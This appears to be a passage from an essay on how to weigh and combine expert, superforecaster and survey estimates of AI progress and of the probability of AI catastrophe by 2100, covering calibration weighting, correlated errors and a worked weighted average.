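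Suppose three experts each answer ten calibration questions and the cutoff is 0.05. To keep the example simple, *C* counts only how often the truth falls outside the 90% range. (The full version also checks how many true values fall between each pair of percentiles.)

| Expert | True values outside the range | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 of 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 86% |
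| Ben | 3 of 10 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.105 | 14% |
| Cleo | 5 of 10 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 0% |

Cleo's ranges are the narrowest, but they miss the true value half the time. Even without the cutoff, she would get less than 1% of the weight. Accuracy scores vary by orders of magnitude, while information scores usually vary by a factor of about three, so an overconfident expert can't gain influence by giving narrow ranges.

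In other fields, these weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies done after 2006, as tested on calibration questions that the analysts had held back.

The Classical Model would be hard to apply to an AI catastrophe, because its calibration questions have to resemble the real one. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank predictions in the same field that will resolve soon as the best calibration questions, and past facts in a neighbouring field as the worst. For example, experts estimating how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 could first estimate recent figures about to appear in an official report. Hanea and Nane also want the calibration questions to have exactly the same format as the real ones, since being good at one kind of estimate doesn't guarantee being good at another.

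There are no official annual figures on AI catastrophes, so forecasters can only be tested on other questions. The available ones are about benchmarks, revenue and incidents, which are related subjects at best, and they cover months instead of decades. The organisers' choice of questions could decide whose estimate of catastrophe counted. In the 2022 tournament, questions about AI progress would have favoured the domain experts, while questions about climate technology would have favoured the superforecasters.

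Colson and Cooke also say that expert judgment is unsuitable in a field that lacks relevant expertise or related measurements, and that real predictive skill may not exist if the outcome depends heavily on how people behave. The danger from AI depends on what companies, governments and criminals do with it. The classical model would be much better suited to near-term AI questions, such as what the longest METR time horizon will be next year.

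### Why more answers may add little

Two people who have read the same essays and work in the same field will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that everyone's error (their estimate minus the truth) has the same variance, σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of *n* estimates is then:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With *m* fully independent estimates it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

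m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here is what this means for 25 interviews, as in the study by Field's team, and for the 2,778 people who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey:

| Correlation between errors | 25 interviews count as | 2,778 survey answers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the survey is hardly better than the interviews, even though it has more than 100 times as many people. The effective number of respondents can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here.

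The formula applies to plain averages and assumes that everyone is equally accurate and equally correlated with everyone else, but real groups contain clusters, such as colleagues at one company. Nobody can measure ρ for extinction forecasts, because that would require knowing the errors, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Errors may well be less correlated in a survey that draws on many countries and specialities than in 25 interviews that began with one team's contacts.

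A wide spread of answers doesn't show that errors are independent. An error that makes everyone's estimate ten points too high doesn't change the spread. For the same reason, a narrow confidence interval around a survey average shows that the organisers asked enough people, but it doesn't account for any mistake those people share.

Interviewing people from a different community helps much more than interviewing more people from the same one. If people's errors within a community have a correlation of 0.5, going from 25 to 50 interviews there raises the effective number of independent interviews only from 1.92 to 1.96. If the 25 extra people come from a second community whose errors are unrelated to the first's, it rises to 3.85. This is a good argument for consulting builders, superforecasters and academics together, if they form their views separately.

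### When panelists listen to builders

Structured forecasts are often not independent of what AI builders say. Some of LEAP's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems relied on Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve one within a year and a half. LEAP reports that people with high forecasts often cited the remark, while people with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed statements by companies.

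Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would help solve one by 2030, about twice the median of both the experts and the superforecasters. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that his forecast depended more on how seriously to take Hassabis than on anything else, and he was surprised that other panelists hadn't given the remark more weight.

Anyone who treats Hassabis's remark and the panel's forecast as separate evidence is therefore partly counting the remark twice. The superforecaster had no independent view of DeepMind's research. He judged how far to believe a chief executive, which he called being a "bullshit filter".

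Hassabis apparently meant the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported in September, about two months after his deadline, that a different company had solved it. Panelists who gave his remark some weight still did better than those who ignored it. A panel's forecast can be more useful than the public statements behind it, as long as readers don't count those statements again at full weight.

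Risk estimates spread the same way. Karger recalls an expert in the 2022 tournament who based forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. If a survey respondent and an AI builder have also read Ord, three estimates that appear separate may all come from his book.

### Matching the source to the question

| Question | Best source | Why | Main weakness |
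|---|---|---|---|
| Facts inside companies | Interviews with staff, and outside inspections | Outsiders can't observe them directly | Companies control access, and speakers choose what to reveal |
| Capabilities in the next year or two | Direct tests, then panels of AI experts | Results soon show who was right | Test scores can overstate usefulness at work |
| When human-level AI will arrive | Panels and surveys that try several wordings | Everyone answers about a stated definition | Wording can move the date by decades |
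| Probability of catastrophe | No single source | Nobody has a relevant record | The answer depends on which group one asks |
| Spread of opinion | Broad surveys | The population and response rate are known | People who don't reply may think differently |
| Reasons for disagreement | Interviews and adversarial collaborations | Participants can explain and question assumptions | The groups are small and unrepresentative |

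Two long-run forecasts can give the same date without confirming each other. The AI Impacts survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the same year for AGI from LEAP's superforecasters. But the two questions define the milestone differently, and the survey's forecast for full automation of labor was 2116. For planning, it's safer to treat both the 2030s and the second half of the century as quite possible than to rely on the match at 2047.

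Panels can show more of the spread of opinion than most surveys do, because they can record how uncertain each person is. LEAP, for example, often asks each person for a range as well as a best guess. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 51% of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. A chart of best guesses would show only the disagreement, so it would leave out about half the total variation and make the experts look more certain than they are.

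Interviews and panels work well in sequence because interviews can uncover an argument and a larger panel can then estimate how likely it is to be right. One LEAP survey did this for the idea that AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### Combining the estimates for 2100

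Only the 2022 tournament collected unconditional forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 12% among domain experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The other estimates need adjusting to give a probability of the same event.

**LEAP experts.** The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. It gives none for moderate progress, so take 4.5%, which is the same ratio above 2% as it is below 10%. The panel's predicted votes for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were 28%, 49% and 23%. They aren't probabilities, but they can serve as rough ones:

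0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.5% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5%

The median AI Impacts respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. Disempowerment needn't kill anyone, so this estimate assumes that half of the 5% is extinction. The tournament's domain experts thought catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, so a 2.5% chance of extinction implies a 10% chance of catastrophe. The half is a guess, and any figure for catastrophe from 5% to 20% would be defensible.

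Evan Hubinger, an AI builder, estimated a more than 10% chance that everyone would die within a decade. His probability for a smaller disaster with a much later deadline must be at least as high, and 20% is a guess at that number.

Two other sources are better left out. The 2023 adversarial collaboration chose people for their extreme views, and most of its sceptics were superforecasters from the tournament, so including it would count some people twice. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a catastrophic outcome in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Ten per cent of humanity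 is more than 800 million people, and no reasonable adjustment could convert the probability of one event into the probability of the other.

The first set of weights below would suit someone who thinks a forecasting record matters most, and the second would suit someone who gives priority to knowledge of AI.

| Source | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Weight if records matter most | Weight if knowledge of AI matters most |
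|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.13% | 50% | 10% |
| LEAP experts | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Tournament domain experts | 12% | 15% | 25% |
| AI Impacts respondents | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Hubinger | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.1%** | **9.7%** |

Changing the weights almost doubles the result. Using the geometric mean of odds instead of the ordinary mean lowers the two results to 4.0% and 8.2%, so the weights matter more here than the averaging method.

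The adjustments matter about as much as the weights. Suppose the true figure for moderate progress could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the survey figure from 5% to 20%, and Hubinger's from 10% to 30%. The first set of weights then gives 4.3% to 6.8%, and the second gives 6.9% to 14%.

Even 4% to 14% is too narrow to be a confidence interval. An average can't fall outside the estimates that go into it, so if every group is wrong in the same direction, as Karger warns they may be, the average will be wrong in that direction too. The five sources also aren't independent. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only about 1.7 independent opinions. The tournament's figures are also four years old, and AI has since advanced faster than its superforecasters expected.

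Karger advises checking whether a decision changes when one group's number replaces another's. Suppose a safety measure would be worth its cost at any risk above 1%. It would be justified under either set of weights, and under the superforecasters' estimate alone. A much more expensive measure, worthwhile only above 7%, would be justified under the second set of weights but not the first. Someone facing that choice should admit the evidence doesn't settle it and look for a cheaper or easily reversed measure.

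A policymaker would also need to know how much each measure reduces the risk, which none of the five sources estimated. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is especially hard for AI. One can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts and compare it with the danger if people try to deflect it. But AI companies make their products more controllable as part of ordinary business, so it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean. A rule that cut the risk by a tenth would lower it by about half a percentage point under the first set of weights and a full point under the second. But whether the rule cuts the risk by a tenth, by half or not at all could matter more than the choice of weights.
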